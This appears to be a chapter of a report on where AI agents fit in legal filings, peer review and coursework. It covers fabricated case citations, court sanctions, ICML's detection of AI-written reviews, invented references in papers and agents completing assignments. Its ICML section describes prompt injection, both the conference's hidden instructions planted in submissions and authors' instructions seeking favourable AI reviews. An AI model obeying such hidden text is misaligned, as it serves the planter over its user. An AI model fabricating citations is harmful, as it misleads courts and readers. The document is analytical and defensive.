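The lawyer or party who presents a court paper has to sign it, so, like a prescription, it needs a particular person's approval. AI can draft the paper in minutes, but the draft may cite court decisions that don't exist. In June 2025, two senior English judges dealt with two such cases in one High Court judgment, *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025).

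### What the lawyers filed and who checked it

Mr Ayinde wanted the London borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision that he wasn't a priority for housing. A law centre took his case and instructed a barrister. She drafted and signed a claim that cited five court decisions that do not exist. The reference number she gave for one belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law "requires" a council to provide housing during a review, although the word in the statute is "may".

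In the second case, Mr Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He and his solicitor relied on 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that do not exist. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge hearing the application.

| Person | Part in the case | What they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Barrister for Mr Ayinde | Drafted and signed the claim | Gave no coherent account of where the cases came from |
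| Law centre | Ran the case | Did not check barristers' citations as a matter of practice |
| Council's solicitor | Opposed the claim | Searched for the five cases and found none |
| Mr Al-Haroun | Did the research, partly with public AI tools | Trusted the results |
| His solicitor | Repeated the research in his own witness statement | Relied on his client |
| Barrister who advised Mr Al-Haroun's side | Read the papers and advised against the application | Did not point out the invented cases |
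| Judge's assistant | Went through the citations | Found that most were invented or misunderstood |

Several people handled these papers before and after they were signed, and each could assume that someone else had read the cases. The first people to look up the cases worked for the opponent or the court. When the council's solicitor reported the problem, the law centre sent a reply, drafted by the barrister, that dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors".

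The barrister denied using AI to research or draft the claim, and the court did not establish that she had. It thought it likely that she had either included false cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully. Either would be contempt of court. The judges did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and questions about her supervision remained unanswered, but they warned that this decision was not a precedent.

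The judgment requires lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, as they would with a trainee's work. Managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take practical measures to ensure everyone complies, and at future hearings of this kind the court will ask whether they did. The judges considered more written guidance insufficient because plenty already existed.

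The possible sanctions range from public criticism and costs orders to striking out the case, referral to a regulator and contempt proceedings, which carry up to two years in prison. Deliberately using false material to interfere with justice is a crime punishable by up to life in prison. Carelessness alone is not contempt, but the court said public criticism by itself would rarely be enough. In the Ayinde case, an earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

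The first widely known case was Mata v. Avianca (2023), in which a New York lawyer filed decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyer submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also produced. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

### Why the duty belongs to the person who signs

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs or files a paper in an American federal court to first make an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. By signing or filing, they certify that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. An invented decision does not count as existing law, and the court can penalise a signer who made no reasonable inquiry.

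A signature under Rule 11 is a stricter form of confirmation than a click on an approval prompt, because it asserts that the signer has done some work. The rule applies whichever tool produced the text, which matters because courts often can't tell which one did. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the tool is identified in only 117 of 587 American entries involving lawyers in the main database of such cases.

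A 2026 Delaware decision shows how strictly courts can apply the duty. In January a senior partner at a large firm signed a brief that an AI tool had helped to revise. The opponents found invented quotations and legal principles in it. He blamed a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version the next day, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He then complained that the opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court.

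Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations. She called the lawyer's signature "a certification to the tribunal" and held that a lawyer can't pass the duty to a paralegal, let alone to an AI program. *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026) reports that in November she ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. Delaware's rule normally makes the firm jointly responsible, but this firm avoided a penalty because it had a clear AI policy, according to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026).

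Brinsa (2026) notes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the partner chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool he used. He had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. His corrected brief would have passed a check that its cases exist, but it cited one real decision for a principle about company directors' financial interests when that decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. Audits of research agents found the same problem with links that work but lead to pages that don't support the claim.

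Several people can sign a document without any of them checking it. In a Kansas patent case described in the National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations*, five lawyers signed two papers with false citations, and none had verified the cases. A product that asks several people to approve the same step could fail in the same way unless it gives each person something specific to check.

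### Do the penalties work?

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal papers, usually invented citations. It contained 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill analysed the 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the time of the analysis.

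Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database leaves out filings that nobody challenged. Some of its 2,334 entries are warnings rather than punishments.

The number of cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Part of this fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. He added 150 cases to the database between October 10 and November 23, and at least 33 of them were from earlier periods, since the database had only 117 from the fourth quarter. Still, the use of AI in court papers has been growing, so even a flat number of cases would be a sign of improvement. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and the data can't show how much the penalties contributed.

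The penalties plainly failed in some individual cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) quotes a Pennsylvania judge's decision about a lawyer who cited an invented case after already being sanctioned for doing the same thing. The lawyer had paid more than $73,000 in sanctions by then and asked the judge to limit the next one to $950.

Other lawyers did check, but with AI. In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. In New York, a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but did not check the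 citations himself, a duty only he could perform, and 14 of its 60 cases did not exist. After he kept filing false citations despite warnings, the court entered judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

Fines alone give lawyers a weak reason to check the cases they cite. Suppose looking up the cases in a brief takes an hour, worth $300. The median monetary penalty in the American lawyers' cases is $3,000, so the check would pay for itself only if at least one unchecked brief in ten led to such a penalty. Even among the 587 cases that reached the database, only 158 have a recorded monetary penalty above $1. Penalties also vary by judge. In August 2026 a federal judge in Delaware, Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026), gave a lawyer only a warning because he understood how serious his mistake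 was. Damage to a lawyer's reputation or licence is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, and 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction.

English courts have had similar problems since Ayinde. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a tracker of suspected and confirmed British cases reached 100 in October.

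The duty to check therefore assigns responsibility clearly but does not reliably prevent errors. Some proposals would strengthen the penalties. Under Rule 11, an opponent who wants sanctions ordinarily must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the paper. In *Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era*, Rodriguez (2026) proposes removing that protection for invented law and letting judges act on their own initiative without proof of bad faith. Without the 21 days, a lawyer who discovers a mistake could have less reason to correct it quickly. Several courts have treated early honesty as a reason for a lighter penalty, which seems a better incentive.

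Another approach is to make the certification more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one American state changed its rules in 2026 to require filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had considered a certificate about AI use and decided against it. A certificate adds nothing to the signer's duty, but it makes the signer address the exact question when filing.

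Courts could also have software look up every citation when a filing arrives, and Charlotin has built such a checker. This would catch nonexistent cases without relying on the signer's attention, much as link tests reduced dead links in research reports. People would then have more time for errors that software handles less well, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument.

### How much checking a task needs

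The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) gives lawyers ethical guidance on generative AI (GAI). As Vaquill quotes it, how much lawyers must verify depends on "the GAI tool and the specific task". A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts, for example, may not have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. Anything that goes to a court needs a full review, including the citations.

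This distinction makes sense, but a small test is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a lawyer checks 60 summaries and finds no mistakes, an error rate of 5% is still plausible by the rule of three, which would mean 30 faulty summaries in a set of 600. That may be acceptable if she is choosing which contracts to read more closely, but not if a single missed clause could decide a sale.

Lawyers also need to check the output of tools made for legal work. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products that retrieve real documents. Newer versions may do better, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with false citations from a lawyer who had used one of these products.

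The English High Court treated a check against an authoritative source as the critical safeguard, and asking the AI to be careful doesn't replace that check. An English tax tribunal had suggested asking a tool to cite specific paragraphs, to give no answer if it is unsure and to list the weaknesses of a case. The High Court doubted that the last two would materially reduce the risk. Asking for paragraph numbers is still useful because it makes the check faster.

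### People who have no lawyer

Rule 11 also binds people who represent themselves, but they often don't know how to check a citation. The High Court's judgment describes an English taxpayer who relied on nine invented tribunal decisions. The tribunal told her that genuine decisions were available on free public websites, which she had never heard of.

Many of these people have no careful lawyer to turn to instead. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, who points out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer and calls it a scandal that AI tools have let so many of them down. If a product refuses to draft a court paper, such a person may file nothing, and a missed deadline can lose a good case just as surely as an invented citation can.

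KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that over a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a judge in Washington state says that people who used to file one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes. Jennifer Gundlach, a law professor, expects AI to make complaints clearer and help people identify valid claims. But a federal judge in Pennsylvania has received AI-written replies that explained why she should dismiss the filer's own case.

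The Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* cites two unpublished American papers in which filings rose sharply but success rates did not change. More people could still benefit. If 10% of claims succeed and claims rise from 100 to 160, six more people win, but 54 more lose. Some of those who lose have to pay costs. An Australian tribunal ordered a former supermarket worker to pay A$1,230 after he pursued a hopeless claim with AI-generated arguments. An early warning that they are likely to lose would help many people most, but chatbots tend to agree with their users.

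The law may restrict even this help. American states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, and advising someone on their particular case can count as practising. In March 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI for practising without a licence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had settled. A broad ruling for the insurer could make AI companies withdraw explanations of the law, which are useful to people who would never file anything.

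### When an agent accepts terms

An agent can also commit its user to a contract. Suppose the insurance patient's agent signs her up for a paid service that helps with appeals, and nobody reads the terms. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract for the parties that use them, even if no person knew about the terms. An electronic agent and a person can form one too. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each action or response. That definition is broad enough to cover today's AI agents, so the patient probably can't escape the contract merely because her agent accepted it.

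Section 10 lets a person undo some mistakes. Suppose the patient tries to order one copy of her medical records from an automated website but types 11 instead of 1. She can undo the mistake if the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must tell the company promptly once she learns of the error and follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and she must not have used or benefited from it. The company can't remove this right in its terms.

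But the section covers errors an individual makes when dealing with *another person's* electronic agent, here the company's website. If the patient correctly asks for one copy and her own agent orders 11, the error isn't hers in the ordinary sense. She could argue that the agent is only a tool, like a keyboard, so its mistake is hers. Even if a court accepted this, section 10 would give her no right to cancel if the website showed a summary before the final click, as most do, because her agent had the chance to correct the order.

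She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which generally holds people to a contract despite an error on their own side unless, for example, the seller had reason to know of the error. An order for 11 copies of the same records might be odd enough to give the seller that reason, but an unwanted subscription would not. The website's summary page therefore protects her only if the agent stops there and shows it to her.

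### From explaining the law to signing

These legal steps need different controls:

| Step | Control |
|---|---|
| Explain the law | No confirmation, but a link to the rule itself and a separate check of any deadline |
| Draft a paper | No confirmation, but a list of every case and quotation with the paragraph it comes from |
| Accept terms | Confirmation, with an explanation of costs, renewals and rights the user gives up |
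| Sign | Unavailable to the agent |
| File | Confirmation of the exact signed document |

Explaining the law should stay widely available because it commits nobody to anything and many people have no other source. Drafting also commits nobody until someone uses the draft. For an ordinary user, the agent should check that each cited case exists before showing her the draft, and remove any case it can't find along with any argument that depends on it. She can then compare the passages from the remaining cases with the draft. A legal aid clinic that can't take on her whole case might still have time to review those passages.

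The agent should show the user the few terms that matter, such as the $200 cap on damages in Doctronic's original terms, because asking the user to approve ten pages would achieve little. A standing permission to accept terms is reasonable for free accounts that the user can close at any time.

The person should do the signing herself, because by signing she vouches for the inquiry and the facts. A citation check can't verify facts that only a witness knows. In one of the 2026 English cases, a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep. Bot Mutiny reports that the Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. An agent can organise what a person has told it, but she must be able to say that the account is her own.

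Once a person has read and signed a document, filing it is mostly mechanical, and an agent can help by uploading it before the deadline. But current rules may treat filing as signing. Under Rule 5 of the federal rules, a filing made through a person's electronic account counts as her signature if she authorised it and her name is in the signature block. An agent with her login could therefore sign for her by filing. The rule doesn't mention AI agents, and it is unclear whether a general instruction such as "handle my case" authorises each paper. Courts could settle this by requiring a separate approval tied to the exact document. That would also slow down a person whose agent can produce ten motions in 20 minutes, which would protect the judge and the opponent as well as the user.

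## Peer review, references and coursework: academic steps

Some academic work has to come from a particular person, unlike a court filing, where it doesn't matter who typed the document as long as the signer has checked it. A conference asks a researcher for her own judgment of a paper, and a university sets an essay so that the student learns by writing it. Having an agent write the review or essay can defeat these purposes even if the result is good.

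In March 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI research conferences, announced that it had rejected 497 papers because in each case an author had used AI to review other people's work after agreeing not to.

### What ICML's reviewers agreed to

In peer review, researchers assess each other's papers before a conference or journal accepts them. Every paper sent to ICML must nominate one of its authors to review other submissions. For 2026, ICML assigned each reviewer one of two policies on AI models:

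| Use of an AI model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining background or unclear passages | No | Yes |
| Finding related work | No | Yes |
| Summarising the paper | No | No |
| Judging its strengths and weaknesses | No | No |
| Suggesting questions for the authors | No | No |
| Polishing a review that the reviewer has written | No | Yes |

Policy A makes an exception for AI built into ordinary tools such as web search and spelling checkers. ICML does not allow area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, to use any generative AI for that work.

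The organisers chose two policies because researchers disagreed. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that 74 of 500 past reviewers answered. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% the permissive policy. About half wanted a ban on LLMs in reviews of their own papers. So few replies give only a rough picture, but ICML didn't force the ban, Policy A, on anyone who strongly opposed it, since every reviewer under it had either chosen it or said that both policies were acceptable.

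### Why the judgment is hard to delegate

A conference needs opinions from several people who know the field and have read the paper. It can query an AI model itself, and so can the authors. If three reviewers pass on the same model's output, the conference gets something closer to one opinion than three.

Reviewers have also promised confidentiality. ICML forbids them to share a submission without the organisers' approval, since it may contain unpublished ideas. Policy B therefore allows only AI tools that don't train on the text and that limit how long they keep it, although the organisers admit that they can't realistically enforce this. Having an agent ask the reviewer to confirm before it uploads the paper wouldn't help, because she has no right to say yes unless the authors and the conference have already agreed.

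The least obvious part of Policy B is its ban on summaries, which the organisers considered incompatible with keeping the assessment human. Although a summary contains no verdict and reviewers must read the whole paper anyway, a reviewer who starts from a summary may never look closely at a weakness it omits.

### How ICML caught violations

The organisers hid an instruction in the file of every submission, asking for two particular phrases to be included in the review. A person reading the paper normally wouldn't see the instruction, but an AI model given the file would receive it. Software picked the phrases at random for each paper, so both were very unlikely to appear in a review by chance. A person then checked every flagged review.

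*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers under Policy A violated it in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews broke the rule. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had been nominated to review on behalf of their own submissions, and ICML rejected those submissions, about 2% of the total.

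False accusations are unlikely, since the organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. Missed violations are much more likely, because the method mainly catches people who upload the file and copy the answer. Researchers knew about the trap for almost the whole review period, and models sometimes failed to follow the instruction. The 1% is also a share of all reviews, including those written under Policy B, so it understates the detected rate under Policy A. If half of all reviews had fallen under Policy A, that rate would have been about 2%. By comparison, Semafor cites an estimate that AI probably wrote 21% of the reviews at another AI conference in 2025.

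### Objections to the trap and the penalty

Nihar Shah, who led the effort, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). Others objected to the method and the penalty.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, argued that setting traps treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing needs. He was reviewing for NeurIPS, another large AI conference, which used hidden instructions later in 2026. Auer found one in a paper and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it. His suspicion was reasonable, since some authors have planted instructions in their papers to get favourable AI reviews. A conference that sets such traps therefore risks harming innocent authors unless it tells reviewers what to do when they find one.

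The computer scientist Ben Recht attacked the whole process in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026). He argues that conferences receive far too many papers to review properly, so people hand the work to AI, and punishing some of them doesn't fix the cause. He expects reviewers to look for hidden instructions before uploading a paper next time. One researcher predicted in Nature's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* that the penalty would demotivate reviewers and push them away from the policy that bans AI.

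The penalty also falls on co-authors who broke no rule. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that a reviewer's neglect could lead to the rejection of her papers whatever their merit, so the consequence wasn't a surprise. It is still hard to defend rejecting a student's paper because her supervisor, a co-author, pasted in an AI review. Barring the offender from submitting for a year would be better targeted, though it would give co-authors less reason to watch one another.

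Relying on disclosure seems to work worse, because it depends on honest reports from the reviewers with the most to hide. ICLR, a third large AI conference, allowed reviewers limited use of AI for its 2027 meeting if they disclosed it. When the reviews came out in November 2026, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman reported in *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* that a detector rated about half of the reviews of her own submissions as mostly AI-written. Detectors make mistakes and her sample is small, but many other authors complained of the same thing.

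### When AI improves a review

There is good evidence that AI can help reviewers who have already formed a view. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, an AI system read more than 20,000 human reviews and commented on vague criticisms, misunderstandings and rude remarks. Reviewers could ignore the comments, and 27% of those who received them revised their reviews. Evaluators who weren't told which versions were revised found the revised ones more informative. The trial doesn't show that the conference then accepted better papers.

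The evidence for AI help with the paper itself is weaker. xz-liu, a researcher who reviewed under Policy B, writes in *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026* that AI caught problems he would have missed. As an author that year, he also received what he took for an AI-written review. NeurIPS has designed a trial that would test such help more rigorously. The trial logs every exchange between reviewer and model, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing how much guidance the reviewers had in using AI.

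Hullman thinks AI is useful when reviewers know enough to judge its suggestions. Otherwise they confidently repeat claims that they can't verify and that the authors may already have considered and dismissed. Hullman would have the conference run tested tools on every paper to check its proofs, statistics and code, and leave questions of importance and novelty to people. This would solve most of the confidentiality problem too, since the conference would control where the papers go.

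### Counting invented references

Authors also submit work they haven't checked, and invented references are the easiest sign to count. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. The count had three stages:

1. Software extracted about 742,000 references from the papers.
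2. It searched for the titles of those that mentioned the conferences or a large preprint server, and flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers as having no close match.
3. The researchers searched for the flagged references by hand. They counted a reference as invented if they found no such work, or if at least two details, such as the authors and the venue, didn't match a similar one.

They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, the share was 3.7%.

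The true number of affected papers is probably higher, because the software skipped many references to other journals and books. However, a real paper with two badly copied details could count as invented. The method also can't show that AI produced the mistake. Google Scholar listed one paper that doesn't exist, and authors who copied the entry may never have used AI. But careless copying is an old problem, so it doesn't easily explain the sharp rise in one year.

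GPTZero, a company that sells a reference checker, also found at least 100 invented references in 51 of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper, so ordinary peer review doesn't reliably catch these errors. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the main American conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

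### Correct the reference or reject the paper?

Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties and recommend giving authors a tool to check references before submission. Reviewers accepted the affected papers for their results, and most contained only one or two suspicious references, which the authors could correct.

In 2026, ACL used software to flag suspicious references during its final checks of accepted papers, and senior organisers confirmed by hand that the cited works didn't exist. ACL then rejected more than 100 papers, whose authors must resubmit through the normal process. The organisers hold that authors must personally confirm that every source exists and is relevant, whether or not AI suggested it.

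arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced a similarly strict penalty in May 2026. Authors who post unchecked AI output, such as an invented reference or a leftover remark from the model, face a one-year suspension. Afterwards, they may have to get papers through peer review before posting them. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, except people listed without their consent. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the main penalty to the collaboration.

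Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, justified the rule in Research Information by saying that readers can't trust anything else in a paper if its authors clearly didn't check what the AI wrote. This is a good argument when a paper still contains the model's remarks or cites several invented works, but it is weaker for one wrong entry copied from a database. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) also doubt that arXiv can enforce the rule at scale.

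Software shouldn't decide who gets a penalty, whatever the penalty is. Sakai and colleagues counted 2,256 papers with exactly one flagged reference, and only 123 of these (5%) contained an invented one. Rejecting papers after one flag would have been wrong about 19 times in 20. Of the 77 papers with four or more flags, 59 (77%) contained an invented reference, so the number of flags is a good guide to which papers a person should check first.

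### Why AI can't be an author

Most large publishers refuse to list an AI model as an author. The usual reason is that an AI tool can't take responsibility for the work, as the Committee on Publication Ethics says in guidance that many journals follow. The tool can't answer a complaint years later or lose its job over faked data. arXiv similarly lets authors use AI but holds everyone who signs responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it.

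The opposing argument is that readers need to know only how a result was produced and whether it is correct. If the paper discloses the AI's part and someone competent has checked the result, a ban on AI authors adds nothing. The ban may even mislead readers by crediting people with ideas they didn't have. The argument is strongest for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line, because its correctness doesn't depend on anybody's honesty.

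A reader can't tell from most papers whether someone really ran the experiment or whether they left out failed attempts. Hullman argues that people can rely on results they haven't seen only if somebody can answer criticism and has something to lose. She adds that developers don't train today's agents to keep a lasting record of their commitments, which makes it hard for the agents to defend or revise a claim consistently. The experience with ICLR's reviewers also suggests that many people won't disclose AI use voluntarily.

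Both sides could accept separating credit from responsibility. A paper would state what the AI contributed, however much that was, and name the people who answer for the result. ICLR already comes close to this for authors. Its 2026 rules require them to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for its output, and papers with undisclosed extensive use face rejection.

### Agents that take the course

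In October 2025 a web developer posted a 16-second video of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, working through an assignment on the course platform Coursera. Fortune (2025) reports that his instruction was "Complete the assignment" and that the work appeared to be meant to take 45 minutes. Fortune calls it a web design assignment, while NDTV reports that the course was about AI ethics.

Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied "Absolutely don't do this". A few weeks earlier, the company had offered Comet to students for free. The Verge reported that Perplexity's own advertisements had shown the same use and that a company spokesperson said cheaters "ultimately only cheat themselves".

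In February 2026, a company called Companion advertised an agent named Einstein that would log in to Canvas, a widely used course platform, and watch lectures, join discussions and submit homework while the student slept. Futurism doubted that it worked as advertised. After protests, Companion rewrote its website to promise flashcards and study plans, then took the tool down. Accounts differ on why. The founder told Times Higher Education (*Strange case of 'Einstein AI' spotlights chatbot concerns*, 2026) that he had received a legal demand from the firm that licenses Einstein's name. A news report quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026) attributes the demand to Instructure, which owns Canvas.

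Other agents can still do the work. Digital Trends' *AI agents are sitting through students’ online courses* summarises a New York Times investigation in which none of the leading AI tools tested refused to write a student's paper. Educators asked AI companies to make agents identify themselves inside online courses, but the companies resisted, citing privacy and security. Course platforms are researching ways to detect agents, but they face the same difficulty as the banks, because an agent using the student's login looks like the student.

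Some educators want the platforms to do more. Foothill College in California drafted a request that Instructure detect and block agents in Canvas. Anthology, which makes the rival platform Blackboard, advises universities to consider changing how they teach. Some professors have brought exams back into the classroom, while others allow AI. According to Spitalniak (2026), a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concluded in August that AI can do almost all of the university's written undergraduate assignments. The committee also wants teachers to be able to change courses quickly, without a year of committee reviews.

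### Why the student's approval doesn't help

An approval prompt protects a user from steps she doesn't want. A student who tells an agent to finish her course wants it to do the work, so she will approve every step. She learns nothing, and her certificate misleads employers who rely on it. Even if she read and corrected each answer, she would be practising a different skill from the one the course was meant to teach.

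Companion's founder compared AI to calculators and argued that education will have to adapt. He has a point about assignments that test something nobody needs to do unaided any more, but the teacher should decide which assignments those are. The comparison also doesn't fit an agent that attends lectures in a student's place.

Even AI meant for teaching can displace learning. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,379 students at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Activity on the course platform fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The trial didn't test agents that complete assignments, but it suggests that replacing ordinary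 coursework can hurt students' results even when nobody intends to cheat.

In-person exams are the most reliable way to keep agents out, but they can exclude students. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) warns that they would especially burden working adults and students with disabilities. A short conversation about submitted work, by video if necessary, would be fairer to these students and still show whether they understand it. However, teachers in large online courses have little time for such conversations.

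### Which academic steps an agent can take

| Step | Disclosure of AI use | Check by a named person | Open to agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Only if the search is part of the method | Every cited source exists and is relevant | Yes |
| Summary | If others will rely on it | Comparison with the original | Yes, but not for a paper under review |
| Analysis | Yes, including choices of data and method | Someone able to explain and repeat it | Yes |
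| Drafting | Yes, if extensive | Every author approves the text | Yes |
| Submission | A statement sent with the paper | Every author approves the exact version | Uploading only |
| Peer review | Yes, for any help the conference allows | The reviewer forms and writes the judgment | Closed for the judgment |
| Assessed work | As the teacher requires | Cannot replace the student's own work | Closed unless the teacher allows it |

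Analysis needs the most detailed disclosure because a finished paper can omit the choices behind it, such as the low sampling limit a participant in *Atlas* discovered by accident. A named co-author should look for such choices in the agent's log.

Authors can withdraw a paper at any time, but each submission takes up the time of several reviewers, and an agent makes it easy to send many. Hullman relays an organiser's report that undergraduates submitted nine papers at once and withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, now allows at most five submissions per author and requires a video in which the authors explain their work. The cap limits the burden on reviewers even if every author has approved every paper.

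For assessed work, the teacher should be able to permit agents to do particular steps. A student who has trouble using a mouse may need an agent to navigate the course site and enter her answers, and a course on AI may require students to use one. A platform could let teachers allow agents to read and navigate but not answer questions, although this limit would work only if agents identified themselves.

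## Decisions by institutions: who must decide, explain and keep records

Unlike a student, who chooses whether to use an agent, someone who applies for a loan, a benefit or a grant usually has no say in whether the institution uses one, and may never learn that it did. The insurance patient is in the same position if her insurer used AI to refuse the claim she is contesting.

Institutions often describe an AI's output as advice and say that a person makes the decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled on a case in which a company made this argument.

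### When a score is the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents.

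The court held that calculating an applicant's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the National Law Review explains. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that the company supplied only a number, not a decision, and that any harm to the applicant came from the lender's independent choice.

The court gave two main reasons. First, the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", which Verfassungsblog (2023) considers the fact that turned the score into a decision. Second, there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, which Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* discusses. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

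The ruling did not ban credit scores. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which was to decide whether German law contains a valid exception.

The same reasoning matters for agents inside a single institution. Suppose a benefits office has an agent that reads each application and recommends approval or refusal, and an official signs the result. If the official follows nearly every recommendation without looking at the file, the agent is effectively making the decisions. The judgment doesn't settle this case directly, because SCHUFA and its lenders were separate companies, but its reasoning makes the official's signature a weak defence against a claim that the decision was automated.

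"Draws strongly" is a vague test, however. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the official depends on the agent, since a good agent and a careful official would also agree most of the time. A better test is whether the official would have reached a different result if the agent had recommended the opposite. The office could check this by giving officials some old files with the recommendation reversed.

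### What explanation a person is owed

In February 2025, the CJEU addressed explanations of automated decisions in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer the contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

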